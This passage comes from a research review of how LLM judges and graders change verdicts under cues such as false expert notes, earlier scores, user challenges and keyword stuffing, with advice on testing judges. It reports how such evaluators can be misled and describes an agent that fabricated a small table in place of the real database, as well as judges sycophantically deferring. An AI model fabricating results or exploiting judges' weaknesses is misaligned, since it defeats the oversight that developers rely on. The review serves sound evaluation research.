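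Notes alleging failure did more harm than notes alleging success on four of the five datasets. On database tasks, notes alleging failure overturned 61% of correct passes, while notes alleging success overturned 34% of correct fails. For web research, the rates were 53% and 14%. Bug fixing was the exception, with rates of 21% and 36%. Brown and colleagues suggest that the bug-fixing agents had often left passing tests behind, and that it may be hard to convince a judge that work failed when its tests pass.

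The wording may explain some of this difference. The expert in the failure note claimed that "some" requirements were unmet, so the judge could agree after finding one debatable point. To agree with the success note, it had to accept that the agent had met every requirement. Each of Liu and Gao's false notes about code concerned a specific safety check, which may be why the alarming notes were easier to refute and did less harm than the reassuring ones.

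### Three ways to reach the wrong verdict

Brown and colleagues compared runs with and without the note, and sorted the harmful flips into three kinds.

In over-trust, the judge investigates about as well as it does without the note and reaches the same conclusion, but then changes its verdict to match the note, as in the database example. Often the judge also finds a reason to read the same evidence more harshly. In a file task, it confirmed that the agent had moved all 21 files to new folders, as it had without the note, but then called some placements debatable and scored the work as 45% complete.

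In cases of hallucination, the judge invents support for the note. After one agent sorted nine files into folders by size, the judge confirmed that the sorting was correct but then speculated that the real test would examine a different folder, although its own commands had shown that it was looking at the right one. Another agent was asked to write three distinct, non-empty macros (stored sequences of editing commands) and did so, but the judge took off points because two were not "meaningful", which the task did not require.

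In under-investigation, the judge stops as soon as it finds something that agrees with the note. One agent had to analyse a company database with about 300,000 employees, but created a 12-row table and analysed that instead. Without a note, the judge made 30 tool calls, compared the two tables and gave the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. When given a note claiming success, it made 11 calls and never counted the rows in the real table. It noticed that the agent seemed to have made up its data, but called this a minor concern and gave the work 95.

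Over-trust accounted for 67% of Claude Sonnet's harmful flips and 75% of Claude Opus's, while the open models' failures were spread more evenly across the three kinds. Better tools would not fix most of the Claude judges' failures, because these judges had usually found the right answer before they gave it up.

(Brown and colleagues attribute the 75% to Opus 4.6 in their introduction, and name 4.6 again in an appendix on the sample they classified. But they name Opus 4.7 in the main description of this same analysis, and in the list of judges, the results and the model settings. The figure very probably belongs to Opus 4.7, though the appendix leaves some doubt.)

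### Can models classify these failures?

Three language models, Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, did the sorting. Each compared the two runs and voted, with Opus breaking ties, so Opus helped to classify its own mistakes. Besides pass or fail verdicts, the sample included scores out of 100 for qualities such as completeness. A ten-point change in these scores counted as a flip, and there was usually no independent right answer.

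To check the models' work, three people independently classified 97 harmful flips on whether the agent had succeeded. They didn't know what the models had decided. All three agreed on 76% of the flips, and at least two agreed on every one. The majority classified 73% as over-trust, 18% as under-investigation and 9% as hallucination.

The models' vote matched the human majority 74.2% of the time, only slightly more often than labelling every flip as over-trust would have (73%). Cohen's kappa was 0.53. DeepSeek-R1 matched the human majority only 34% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing among three options. Opus alone matched it 77.3% of the time, more often than the three-model vote.

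The models' main error was to see too much invention. They classed 26 of the 97 flips as hallucination, and people classed only 9 that way. Of the 17 or so that people saw differently, most were over-trust. (Brown and colleagues write that the models found 53 of 59 over-trust cases, but 73% of 97 is about 71. If the 53 is right, the models found three-quarters of them, not nine-tenths.)

The human check therefore supports the conclusion that over-trust is the most common failure, and suggests the models undercounted it. It can't confirm the separate figures for Opus and Sonnet because Brown and colleagues don't break down the human labels by judge.

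### When the note is right

Each note contradicted the judge's first verdict, so when that verdict was wrong, the note was true and changing the verdict corrected it. All four judges changed wrong verdicts more often than right ones. Opus changed 65% of its wrong verdicts and 38% of its right ones, and Sonnet changed 33% and 11%. This may be because the judges gave some weight to the evidence, or because they were wrong mainly on difficult items, where any verdict is easier to change.

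The models attributed about a third of the helpful flips to better investigation. In one web research task, an agent had claimed that the film *Fanny and Alexander* was on director Ari Aster's list of favourites. The website blocked the judge in both runs. Without a note, the judge assumed the claim was plausible and passed the work. With a note alleging failure, it looked for an archived copy of the page, found the list and saw that the film wasn't on it. In most of the other helpful flips, the judge either interpreted the same evidence differently or simply deferred to a note that happened to be true.

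A remedy that teaches the judge to ignore notes will lose some of these corrections. Brown and colleagues tried four remedies with Sonnet. The last column of the table applies the rates to a hypothetical judge that gets 75 of 100 items right and then receives a note contradicting every verdict.

| Remedy | Harmful flips | Helpful flips | Net change in correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | −6.0 |
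| One-line warning that earlier reviews may be unreliable | 5% | 12% | −0.8 |
| Grading advice distilled from the judge's past failures | 8% | 13% | −2.8 |
| Checklist that demands evidence for each requirement | 16% | 19% | −7.3 |
| Second model call that overturns unsupported fails | 16% | 29% | −4.8 |

(The rates without a remedy don't match Sonnet's overall rates in the main experiment, about 11% and 33%, so the researchers may have tested the remedies on a different selection of runs.)

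Brown and colleagues stress that the warning removed a larger share of the helpful flips than they would like. It was still the best of the four options for this judge, which is usually right and so has many more correct verdicts to lose than wrong ones to correct. The checklist did worse than no remedy.

The balance depends on how often the notes are true. For every 100 contradicted verdicts that were right, the warning saves 13. For every 100 that were wrong, it prevents 18 corrections. It therefore raises accuracy only if the judge is right in more than

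18 / (13 + 18) ≈ 58%

of the cases where the note contradicts it. With random or outdated notes, it usually will be. A careful human reviewer who disagrees with the judge could easily be right more than 42% of the time, and the warning would then do more harm than good. Brown and colleagues also wrote the warning knowing what kind of note the judge would receive, so it might work less well against other hints.

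### A score left over from an earlier round

Many systems have a model write a draft, score it, and send it back for revision if the score is too low. The old score can stay in the prompt when the judge grades the next draft. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues tested how the old score affects the new one in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026).

The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 20 competent but unexceptional texts: five summaries, five code reviews, five pieces of creative writing and five factual answers. Eight judges scored each text from 0 to 5, and a score of at least 4 counted as acceptance. In one version of the prompt, the judge received only the task, the text and the criteria. The second version added that the text was a revision, and the third also gave the attempt number and a previous score drawn at random from 0 to 3.99. The text was the same in all three versions.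 Each judge was run on each version of each text 100 times at each of four temperature settings, for a total of 192,000 attempted evaluations, of which 185,271 produced a usable score.

When the prompt included the attempt number and old score, Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by 0.71 points on average and GPT-4.1's by 0.41. Five other models showed smaller drops, and only Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear effect. Because many texts were close to the threshold, acceptance rates also fell, by 22 percentage points for Sonnet and 14 for GPT-4.1. Code reviews were the least affected, with an average drop of 0.05 points, compared with about 0.3 for the other three kinds of text.

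The very large number of runs makes the averages precise for these 20 texts, but 20 is a small sample of the texts that judges grade. The old score may not have caused the drop, because the same block of text also mentioned the attempt number.

"Anchoring" may not be the right word for it either. An anchor of 1.0 should pull the new score down further than an anchor of 3.9, but when Kapetanovic and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on one piece of creative writing, the size of the old score made almost no difference. The average score was 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when they called the text a revision, and 4.36 when they included an old score. The judge seems to have reacted to a history of rejection rather than to the number. On one of the summaries, however, GPT-4.1's score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the old score, which looks more like anchoring.

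The same researchers, who work for the messaging company Infobip, also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 items from a system that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content. Human labels served as the correct answers. An older model had mislabelled 222 of the items. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it wasn't shown the old label and 11.3% when it was. For the other 219 items, the researchers supplied a false earlier label. GPT-4.1 had labelled 167 of these correctly without the false label, but switched to it on 17 of the 167 (10.2%) when it was shown.

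A warning to disregard such information worked on these labels. Accuracy was 74.4% with and without the false label. The warning failed on numerical scores, at least for the one summary tested. GPT-4.1's score fell by 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. Asking for step-by-step analysis increased the drop to 0.63 points. A developer who tested the warning only on labels or only on scores could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

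### Challenges after the verdict

A judge can also receive a contrary opinion after it has decided, for instance when someone appeals a moderation decision. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini choose the better answer in each of 100 pairs, then challenged each choice. Repeating the original request changed 1% of the verdicts, and a neutral invitation to reconsider changed none. An argument for the rejected answer changed 49% on average, and a claim that experts disagreed changed 74%.

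In a further test, the challenger argued for an answer picked without regard to the judge's choice, so about half the challenges supported the existing verdict. The judges changed 19.4% of their verdicts. They moved away from the recommended answer about as often as towards it, so they abandoned roughly a fifth of their verdicts whether the challenger agreed or disagreed with them. This is hard to reconcile with the 49%, but it suggests that pressure can make these judges change their verdicts without favouring the recommended answer.

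*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, covers nine newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models judged whether texts were safe, toxic, written by AI, or evasive about politics. Trivial changes to the prompt altered 2% to 9% of their verdicts. The table shows how many yes-or-no verdicts had changed after one challenge and after ten.

| Challenge | After one | After ten |
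|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% |
| A counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| An expert disagrees | 21.5% | 26.0% |
| Three independent reviewers disagree | 32.3% | 43.5% |
| Another model argues, adapting to the replies | 30.5% | 54.5% |

Citing invented reviewers changed the most verdicts at first, but a model that could adapt its arguments eventually changed more. Results varied widely between tasks. Averaged over the nine judges, the claim about three reviewers changed 25% of yes-or-no verdicts on toxicity and 71% on whether AI had written a text, which is hard to tell from the text alone. Across all tasks and types of challenge, GPT-5 kept 42% of its verdicts and the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 kept 81%.

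The researchers chose borderline items, so the results understate how stable the judges would be on ordinary ones. On an unfiltered sample for one safety task, the share of verdicts that changed was 5 to 13 percentage points lower for every challenge except the adaptive one. Items on which the nine judges initially disagreed were also the easiest to flip, so disagreement can help identify unreliable verdicts.

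Where there was a right answer, 56% to 63% of the changes under scripted pressure were for the worse. Dutta and Moharir found a similar 64%. These figures don't show that judges tend toward wrong answers because, as with the false notes, a judge that is usually right has more right verdicts to change than wrong ones. In Dutta and Moharir's test, 68% of the verdicts initially agreed with human preferences. Challenges changed 45% of those and 54% of the rest, so the judges were slightly more likely to change a wrong verdict than a right one.

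The timing of an argument may matter as much as its content. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) took multiple-choice questions that two models had answered differently. They showed one model the other's full reasoning, either as a user's reply to the first model's answer or side by side with that answer for a fresh comparison. GPT-4.1 abandoned 23.5% of its correct answers when the argument came as a reply and 13.4% in the side-by-side comparison. Llama 3.3 70B abandoned 80.3% and 43.4%, respectively. GPT-4o-mini was the only one of the eight models that did worse in the comparison.

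On average, the models gave up 75.7% of their correct answers when the user simply asserted that the answer should be a particular letter, and 45.2% when the user supplied full reasoning. Kim and Khashabi recommend presenting a disputed answer to the model as a new evaluation in a new session. The model can then consider the objection without a user to agree with, though GPT-4.1 still gave up about one in eight of its correct answers.

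## Whether "cognitive bias" is the right description

Researchers who study LLM judges often borrow terms from psychology, where a cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a standard of good judgment, such as the rules of probability. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) traces the idea to Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, whose experiments on people made anchoring and framing famous. The paper leaves open whether language models respond as people do or have their own patterns.

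Calling a changed verdict a cognitive bias implies that the judge should have kept its verdict and that the change has a similar cause to the bias in people. A paired test can't establish either claim, because it shows only that the cue changed the verdict.

### How the terms reached LLM judges

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, had 16 models compare answers to 50 questions and measured six biases, none of which was confirmation bias. Four were preferences for an answer because of its position, its length, the name of the model that wrote it, or the judge having written it. The other two were the bandwagon effect (siding with the majority) and distraction by an irrelevant remark.

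The test for the bandwagon effect added an invented statistic, such as "85% believe that System Star is better." ChatGPT chose the system favored by the invented majority in 86% of comparisons and GPT-4 in none, while random choice would have done so in 25%. Another test added an irrelevant remark that one of the systems likes to eat oranges and apples. The remark hardly affected ChatGPT, which chose that system 6% of the time, but Vicuna, a smaller open model, chose it 78% of the time.

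Koo and colleagues also tested people, who followed the majority 47% of the time and the irrelevant remark 35% of the time. The paper describes the models' biases as an amplification of human ones. That fits Vicuna, which followed the majority 81% of the time, but not GPT-4, which followed it less often than people did.

Some of the names borrowed from psychology have changed meaning. "Compassion fade" originally meant that people feel less empathy as the number of people in need grows. Koo and colleagues use it for a change in the judge's verdict when the prompt gives real model names instead of aliases.

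Jessica Echterhoff and colleagues instead had models decide on college applications in *Cognitive Bias in High-Stakes Decision-Making with LLMs* (2024). They tested five biases: anchoring, framing, group attribution (judging people by their group), primacy (favouring what comes first) and status quo bias (favouring the existing option). *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (2025) adapts their data. Its framing test asks the model about the same student twice, once whether it would admit the student and once whether it would reject them.

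Affonso credits Echterhoff and colleagues with showing that models are susceptible to framing, confirmation bias and keyword manipulation, but only framing is correct. As Malberg and colleagues point out, Echterhoff's study covers five biases and a single scenario, student admissions, so it has no product descriptions in which to insert keywords. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) had already mistakenly listed confirmation bias among the biases that Echterhoff and colleagues detected.

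Affonso's market simulation relies on the wrong citation for one number, how strongly a seller's manipulative description attracts the AI buyer, so no cited measurement supports that number. The main conclusion does not depend heavily on it. Position bias alone left the simulated consumers 29.4% worse off, compared with 37.1% for all the biases together, and manipulation alone left them better off. Affonso could have cited Alaofi and colleagues' tests on search passages as evidence on keywords.

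Newer test suites often reuse older ones, which helps keep the vocabulary of cognitive bias in use. Malberg and colleagues wrote 30,000 tests for 30 biases, all set in management, and ran them on 20 models. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) adapts scenarios for nine biases from earlier datasets, including theirs, and studies how biased messages from a user affect the model's reasoning.

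### Testing confirmation bias directly

In most of the experiments on false notes and reassuring prompts, someone else suggests a conclusion to the judge. A judge that accepts it may be using the evidence selectively, or it may be treating the note's writer as reliable. Malberg and colleagues' test of confirmation bias avoids this problem because it doesn't include anyone else's verdict.

They tell the model that it is responsible for a proposal and list several arguments against it. In one version the model has not yet decided on the proposal, and in the other it already has. The model then chooses what share of the arguments is relevant, from 0% to 100%. If it dismisses more of them after deciding, it gets a positive score:

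score = (share before deciding − share after deciding) / the larger of the two

A model that calls 80% of the arguments relevant before the decision and 60% afterwards scores (80 − 60) / 80 = 0.25.

GPT-4o's average score was 0.00, although at least some other models showed the bias. GPT-4o scored 0.66 on the bandwagon test in the same suite. Other people's opinions can apparently sway a model easily even if it doesn't defend its own decisions.

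A positive score on this test could be reasonable, because an objection may really matter less once it is too late to act on it. The researchers also only told the model that it had made the decision, and it may treat that differently from a verdict it has just written.

*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study, covering 45 models, eight biases and 2.8 million responses. Psychologists wrote the 220 basic scenarios, and the researchers presented each one with five levels of detail in the prompt. Confirmation bias was the least common of the eight at every level, with biased answers in 10% to 13% of cases, compared with 44% to 53% for framing.

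GPT-4.1 gave a biased answer to only 0.8% of the confirmation questions, but in Kim and Khashabi's experiment it gave up 23.5% of its correct answers when a user argued against them.

In an example from Knipper and colleagues, someone with a fever, a sore throat and fatigue thinks it is probably flu. A doctor says it might be strep, a bacterial infection, but that it is too early to tell. Then asking for flu medication counts as confirmation bias. A model that always defers to doctors would do well on this question, so a model can have a low rate of confirmation bias and still strongly tend to accept an expert's verdict.

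The scoring is also generous, because an answer that has nothing to do with the options counts as resisting the bias.

Whether an answer counts as biased depends on the standard of good judgment, as another example from Knipper and colleagues shows. A user meets an electrician and a therapist, one in overalls and boots and the other in dress trousers and a shirt, and has to guess which is the therapist. The researchers say each person is equally likely to be the therapist, and they count choosing the smartly dressed one as representativeness bias, the mistake of judging by stereotypes. But electricians probably wear overalls to work more often than therapists do, so the clothes are evidence and the guess is a good one. Representativeness was the most common bias in the study at every level of detail, with biased answers in 49% to 60% of cases, but some of those answers may have been sensible.

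### Threshold priming in batches of search results

Falk Scholer and colleagues found that people labelling search results tended to score later documents higher if the first ones they saw were poor. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, tested whether this effect, called threshold priming, also occurs when a model labels several passages in one request.

The experiment used ten queries from TREC's 2019 collection, with 20 trials for each. Each batch came in two versions that ended with the same four or eight passages, which human assessors had given a 2 on the usual scale from 0 to 3. One version began with passages that deserved a 3, and the other began with the same number of passages that deserved a 0.

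GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B all gave the final passages lower scores after good passages than after bad ones. In batches of four plus four, GPT-4 did this on nine of the ten queries. Llama 2 70B did the same in those batches, but it showed no clear effect with four plus eight. With eight plus eight, it gave higher scores after good passages, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049).

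This is an error because the scale defines each score by what the passage contains, not by how it compares with its neighbours. The experiment can't show whether the models also became worse at telling good passages from bad ones, since all the final passages deserved the same score.

The direction of the effect is hard to explain with a term from psychology. In this experiment, good passages pushed later scores down, whereas anchoring would have pulled them towards the earlier scores. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment, a low score from an earlier round lowered the new one, as anchoring would. Psychologists have names for both results, so the names alone don't predict which will occur.

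### Looking for biases inside the network

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, studied what happens inside a model when it gives a biased answer. They distinguish cognitive biases from "evaluation biases", which affect models that judge text. They define a cognitive bias as a systematic and reproducible deviation from the correct answer in a task where that answer can be calculated. This definition doesn't require a human-like cause. The distinction between the two categories is unclear in practice, since *CogBias* uses Koo and colleagues' tests of LLM judges for one of its four families of cognitive bias.

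As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Huang and colleagues recorded these for pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair encouraged the model to rely on a mental shortcut, for example by suggesting that options listed first may deserve more attention, and the other discouraged that shortcut. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations, to tell which kind of prompt the model had read. The probe was right 97.8% of the time on average.

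That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two prompts were worded differently. For social biases, one version called demographic information a useful cue, and the other said it does not reliably predict behaviour. The researchers kept the rest of the prompt the same, which helps, but the probe may still have detected the instruction rather than the bias.

Steering provides better evidence because it changes what the model does. Huang and colleagues used the difference between the two sets of activations as a "bias direction" and pushed the activations away from it while the model answered. Biased answers fell by 26% to 32%. Llama 3.3 70B performed almost as well as before on 25 other benchmarks, but Qwen2.5 72B lost up to 19 percentage points when the steering targeted biases of judgment, so in that case the steering changed much more than the bias.

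The bias directions in different models were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.01, where 1 would mean the same direction. Separately trained networks have no common order for their internal features, so a figure close to zero would be expected even if they had learned the same bias in the same way. The low similarity is therefore not evidence that each model has its own mechanism. Steering reduced biases to similar degrees across the models (r = 0.62), which Huang and colleagues interpret as a sign of shared organisation.

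The results suggest that "cognitive bias" covers several different processes within one model. Biases of judgment, such as anchoring, required strong steering in the early layers, while stereotyping and the tendency to pick the first option responded to weak steering in the middle layers. Prompts that warned against the bias greatly reduced the preference for the first option but lowered accuracy on the judgment tasks by 4.4%.

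The study is less informative about confirmation bias. Huang and colleagues cite Nickerson's review of the subject when they introduce their family of social biases, but the questions they chose for that family test for stereotypes.

### Four possible explanations

At least four explanations could account for a judge that changes its verdict in response to a cue. They make different predictions:

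| Explanation | When the cue should work best | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A human-like bias learned from text | In the conditions where it works on people | Models reverse a well-established human effect |
| A shortcut based on word overlap | When the cue repeats words from the query or criteria | The same words have different effects depending on how they are used |
| Agreeableness from training | When the user states an opinion | The judge abandons verdicts that the user supports |
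| Reasonable use of testimony | When the source is reliable and the judge is unsure | A weak source overturns a well-founded verdict |

Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, give the first explanation. People's biases affect what they write, so a model trained on their writing can inherit them. Threshold priming fits this account, and so do most of the biases Malberg and colleagues tested, which went in the same direction as in people. Two went strongly the other way. People tend to keep existing arrangements, and investors tend to hold on to shares that have lost money, but on average the models preferred change in both tests. Scores also varied widely between models trained on broadly similar text, from 0.01 for Mistral Small to 0.80 for GPT-3.5 Turbo on the bandwagon test.

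Word overlap explains some of the search results well. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, Gemma 3 4B gave a passage about as much credit for mentioning the query's words as for answering the query. But word overlap is a poor explanation for the effect of the false notes that Brown and colleagues gave to judges with tools. Notes that stated errors as fact had far more effect than notes that asked the judges to check for the same errors, so the judges must have been responding to more than the words describing the errors.

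Agreeableness may come from the ratings that developers use to train chatbots, because people tend to rate responses they agree with more highly. Huang and colleagues cite research that traces sycophancy to this kind of training, and a study by Itay Itzhak and colleagues in which training models to follow instructions amplified some biases. This account would explain why GPT-4.1 gave up more correct answers when the objection came as a user's reply than when it saw both answers side by side. But it still gave up some in the side-by-side comparison, where there was no user to agree with. The account is even harder to apply to Dutta and Moharir's judges, which abandoned about a fifth of their verdicts whether or not the challenger agreed with them.

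The remaining possibility is that the judges give a claim more weight because a reliable source made it, as people often do. Several of Brown and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their notes had more effect when the wording cited an expert or sounded certain. Repeating a claim made no difference, which is sensible because repetition adds no evidence. Whether the judges gave the expert a reasonable amount of weight is a separate question that takes some arithmetic to answer.

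### When should a judge defer?

Suppose a judge is 95% sure that a piece of work deserves a pass. It then learns that an expert has failed the work, and it knows that this expert is right 90% of the time, for good and bad work alike. Bayes' rule gives the new odds of a pass:

new odds = old odds × P(expert says fail | work is good) / P(expert says fail | work is bad)

The old odds are 0.95 / 0.05, or 19 to 1. The expert wrongly fails good work 10% of the time and correctly fails bad work 90% of the time, so:

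new odds = 19 × 0.10 / 0.90 ≈ 2.1

Odds of 2.1 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 68%, so the judge should still pass the work, but with much less confidence than before.

If the expert is right 99% of the time, the odds become 19 × 0.01 / 0.99 ≈ 0.19, so the probability of a pass drops to about 16% and the judge should now change its verdict. In general, if an expert is equally reliable on good and bad work, the judge should switch when the expert's accuracy is higher than the judge's confidence.

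Three experts who are each right 90% of the time would also be enough, provided they worked independently. The odds would then be 19 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.026, a probability of under 3%. If two of them copied the third, the three count as one expert and the probability goes back to 68%.

A judge can therefore reason well and still reach the wrong verdict. If an expert is right 99% of the time, a sensible judge will often defer to the expert even in the 1% of cases where the expert is wrong. The harmful flip rate counts all such cases as failures. Developers want to know about these failures, but a high rate doesn't prove that the judge was irrational.

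Brown and colleagues' database example looks like a real error by this standard. The judge was 99% confident in a pass without the note and 70% confident in a fail with it. Taking those figures at face value, the change would be justified only if the expert were right about 99.6% of the time, and the judge had no information about the expert's record.

But a judge's stated confidence may be far too high. The Claude Opus 4.7 judge in that study was right 76.3% of the time without a note. If it could not tell its right verdicts from its wrong ones, it should have treated each as about 76% likely to be right. Disagreement from an expert who is right 90% of the time would then lower that probability to 26%, so the judge should defer every time. Deferring is a mistake when the judge has better grounds for its verdict than the expert is likely to have, as this one did after checking all 200 rows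 of the database.

Bayes' rule also helps to separate deference from confirmation bias. The expert's opinion should count once, as one more piece of evidence. Suppose the judge also reads everything else more harshly because of that opinion, and so treats evidence worth 19 to 1 as worth only 4 to 1. Multiplying by 1/9 for the expert then gives odds of 0.44, or a probability of 31%, and the judge fails work that it should have passed because it has counted the same opinion twice. This double counting is closer to Nickerson's sense of confirmation bias than over-trust is, because an over-trusting judge reads the other evidence correctly and then sets it aside.

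The order of the evidence shouldn't matter either, because multiplying the odds in a different order gives the same answer. Malberg and colleagues test this by giving a model three arguments for one option and a statement that it is clearly better, then three arguments for the other. They then swap the options, in case one set of arguments is stronger. GPT-4o tended to favour whichever option came first, with a score of 0.33. A judge with this tendency would give too much weight to a note it reads before investigating.

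Brown and colleagues did not give their expert a track record, so nobody can calculate how much weight the expert's note deserved. A direct test would tell the judge that the expert has been right 60%, 90% or 99% of the time, and compare the judge's change in confidence with the change given by Bayes' rule. A judge that uses testimony well should respond very differently to the three figures, while one that just tends to agree with whatever it is told may not.

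### Are the psychological names useful?

The names of human biases have helped researchers find effects they might not have thought to look for. Chen and colleagues tested language models for threshold priming because Scholer and colleagues had found it in people, and they could adapt an existing design. Malberg and colleagues based their test of confirmation bias on experiments in which people weigh evidence for and against something. Psychologists have also argued for decades about what such experiments prove, and knowing those arguments can save researchers from repeating old mistakes.

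A familiar name can make an effect seem already explained. Someone who reads that a model has confirmation bias may assume that the model becomes attached to its beliefs, when the experiment showed only that it accepted a reviewer's note. Affonso uses the vocabulary of cognitive bias freely but acknowledges that models' biases often differ from people's. For most of the effects in LLM judges, nobody has shown that the mechanism is the same as in people.

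Assuming a shared mechanism can also lead to the wrong remedy. Sumita and colleagues tried two methods that help to reduce bias in human crowdworkers. A reminder to beware of the bias also helped GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The other method, which asks people to answer as they think the majority would, increased GPT-3.5's bias on the bandwagon test. The model followed the invented majority in 52% of comparisons without the instruction and 95.5% with it.

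Sumita and colleagues told the model in the prompt what 80% of people believed and then asked it to answer as most people would. Siding with the majority was therefore the correct response, but they count it as a stronger bias.

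## Testing and protecting a model that ranks or grades

Anyone who uses an LLM judge, such as a search team, a teacher, a marketplace or an AI developer, can find out whether a cue changes its verdicts by running a paired test on items they already have. They don't need to work out why first. Choosing the items is the hard part, because ordinary work contains too few of the ones that matter most.

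### Choosing items and cues

Every item needs a right verdict that doesn't come from a language model. Some possible choices are:

| Tester | Items with known answers | Bad items to include | Cues to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search team | Passages that assessors have labelled | Search results on a neighbouring topic | The whole query as a heading |
| Teacher | Last year's marked answers | Neat solutions with one error | "I am certain", "I'm not sure" |
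| Marketplace | Lists in which one product meets every requirement | Products that miss one requirement | A best-seller claim, a famous brand |
| AI developer | Agents' work that an automatic check has graded | Failed work that looks finished | An earlier reviewer's note |

At least half of the items in the test set should be bad. Only about 7.5% of the student feedback in Jain and colleagues' study was invalid, and at that rate a tester would have to read 4,000 ordinary items to find 300 bad ones, so it is quicker to collect them on purpose. Most should be near misses, because the cues that Tang and colleagues tried had little effect when one option was clearly better. A few should be hopeless, such as a blank answer, because some judges pass those too.

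The judge should get the same prompt as in daily use, including any old scores, notes and author names that the system normally adds. It should then grade each item twice unchanged, once with a cue in the item's favour and once with a cue against it. Each cue should be tested alone, preferably in two wordings, because a single phrase can have an odd effect. For example, Chu and Hou's most extreme claim of authority worked less well on Claude than a milder one.

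Suppose a judge gets 270 of 300 good items and 240 of 300 bad items right without a cue. These invented numbers show how its verdicts might change:

| | Second unchanged run | "An expert approved this" | "An expert found a fault" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good items, right verdict turns wrong (of 270) | 6 | 2 | 41 |
| Good items, wrong verdict turns right (of 30) | 5 | 14 | 1 |
| Bad items, right verdict turns wrong (of 240) | 7 | 43 | 2 |
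| Bad items, wrong verdict turns right (of 60) | 6 | 1 | 25 |

The approving note lowers accuracy from 85% to 80%. The harmful flip rate on bad items is 18% (43/240) with the note and 3% on the unchanged rerun, so the note accounts for about 15 points. Pooling good and bad items would give a rate of 9% (45/510) and make the problem look half as large.

The note alleging a fault lowers accuracy by less than three points, because the 26 verdicts it corrects offset many of the 43 it makes wrong. The tester should report the two numbers separately, since correcting one student's mark doesn't help another who loses a deserved pass.

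With the approving note, the judge accepts 94% of good items instead of 90%, and 34% of bad items instead of 20%. Its d′ hardly changes (2.12 without the note and 1.97 with it), so this is mostly a criterion shift. A stricter pass mark would correct for it if every item carried the note, but usually only some do, and the stricter mark would penalise the rest.

### How many items are enough

A test in which the cue flips nothing doesn't prove that it never will. If the true flip rate is p, the chance of seeing no flips in n independent items is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

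p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a test finds no flips in 300 items, the true flip rate is probably below 1%. If it finds none in 100 items, the upper limit is 3%, and for none in 30 items it is 9.5%. A single flip in 300 items raises the limit to about 1.6%.

For the harmful flip rate, n counts only the items that the judge got right without the cue. The invented judge got 240 of its 300 bad items right, so the tester would need about 375 bad items to have 300 that could flip. Running the same items again, as Kapetanovic and colleagues did with their 20 texts, doesn't add to n.

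Expert labels cost more than running the model. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, part of Google's documentation for web developers, recommends 30 high-quality expert labels over 300 from people who don't know the subject. A judge based on one expert's labels inherits that person's biases. Adding a second expert reveals disagreements, but two people can't break a tie. Thirty labels may be plenty for improving a prompt, but they are too few to rule out a flip rate of 5%.

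A tester should also set some items aside for a final test. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* describes revising the prompt until the judge matches the human verdicts, then testing it on new inputs. The new inputs matter, since much of the apparent benefit of Liu and Gao's reworded notes disappeared on new code.

### A small error in a long list

False positives do the most harm when good items are rare. Take another invented example, in which a search engine has 1,000 candidate passages for a query and only 10 are relevant. The judge accepts 9 of those 10. The table shows what happens if its false positive rate rises from 1% to 3%, perhaps because some page owners have stuffed their pages with keywords:

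| | 1% false positives | 3% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant passages accepted | 9 | 9 |
| Irrelevant passages accepted | about 10 | about 30 |
| Share of accepted passages that are relevant | 47% | 23% |
| Relevant passages in the top ten, on average | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with human labels | 98.9% | 96.9% |

(The top-ten figures assume that the judge gives all accepted passages the same score, so their order is random.)

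The searcher gets half as many useful results, while agreement with people drops by only two points. Cohen's kappa would reveal the problem in this collection, as it falls from 0.62 to 0.36. But testers often use a balanced sample, and on 100 relevant and 100 irrelevant passages, the same change lowers agreement only from 94.5% to 93.5% and kappa from 0.89 to 0.87. A team that tests on a balanced sample should therefore use the two error rates from that sample to recalculate the results for the real mix of items.

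The same arithmetic applies when a judge looks for rare failures. MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers, uses judges to check its products' messages for problems such as risks to student safety. Russell (2026) reports in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* that only 0.6% of the judges' flags (about one in 167) pointed to a real failure, so the company's analysts were spending their time on false alarms.

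MagicSchool then made three changes. It now flags a message only if every repeated run of the judge fails it, uses a model chosen for the task in each of its 21 evaluators, and applies less strict rubrics. The share of flags that were right rose to 49%, and the evaluators still caught every case in a synthetic set of extreme failures. That set can't show whether the less strict rubrics let milder failures through. Requiring every run to fail a message also helps only with errors that vary from run to run, so a phrase that misleads the judge every time will still produce the wrong verdict.

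### Nine strategies on five judges

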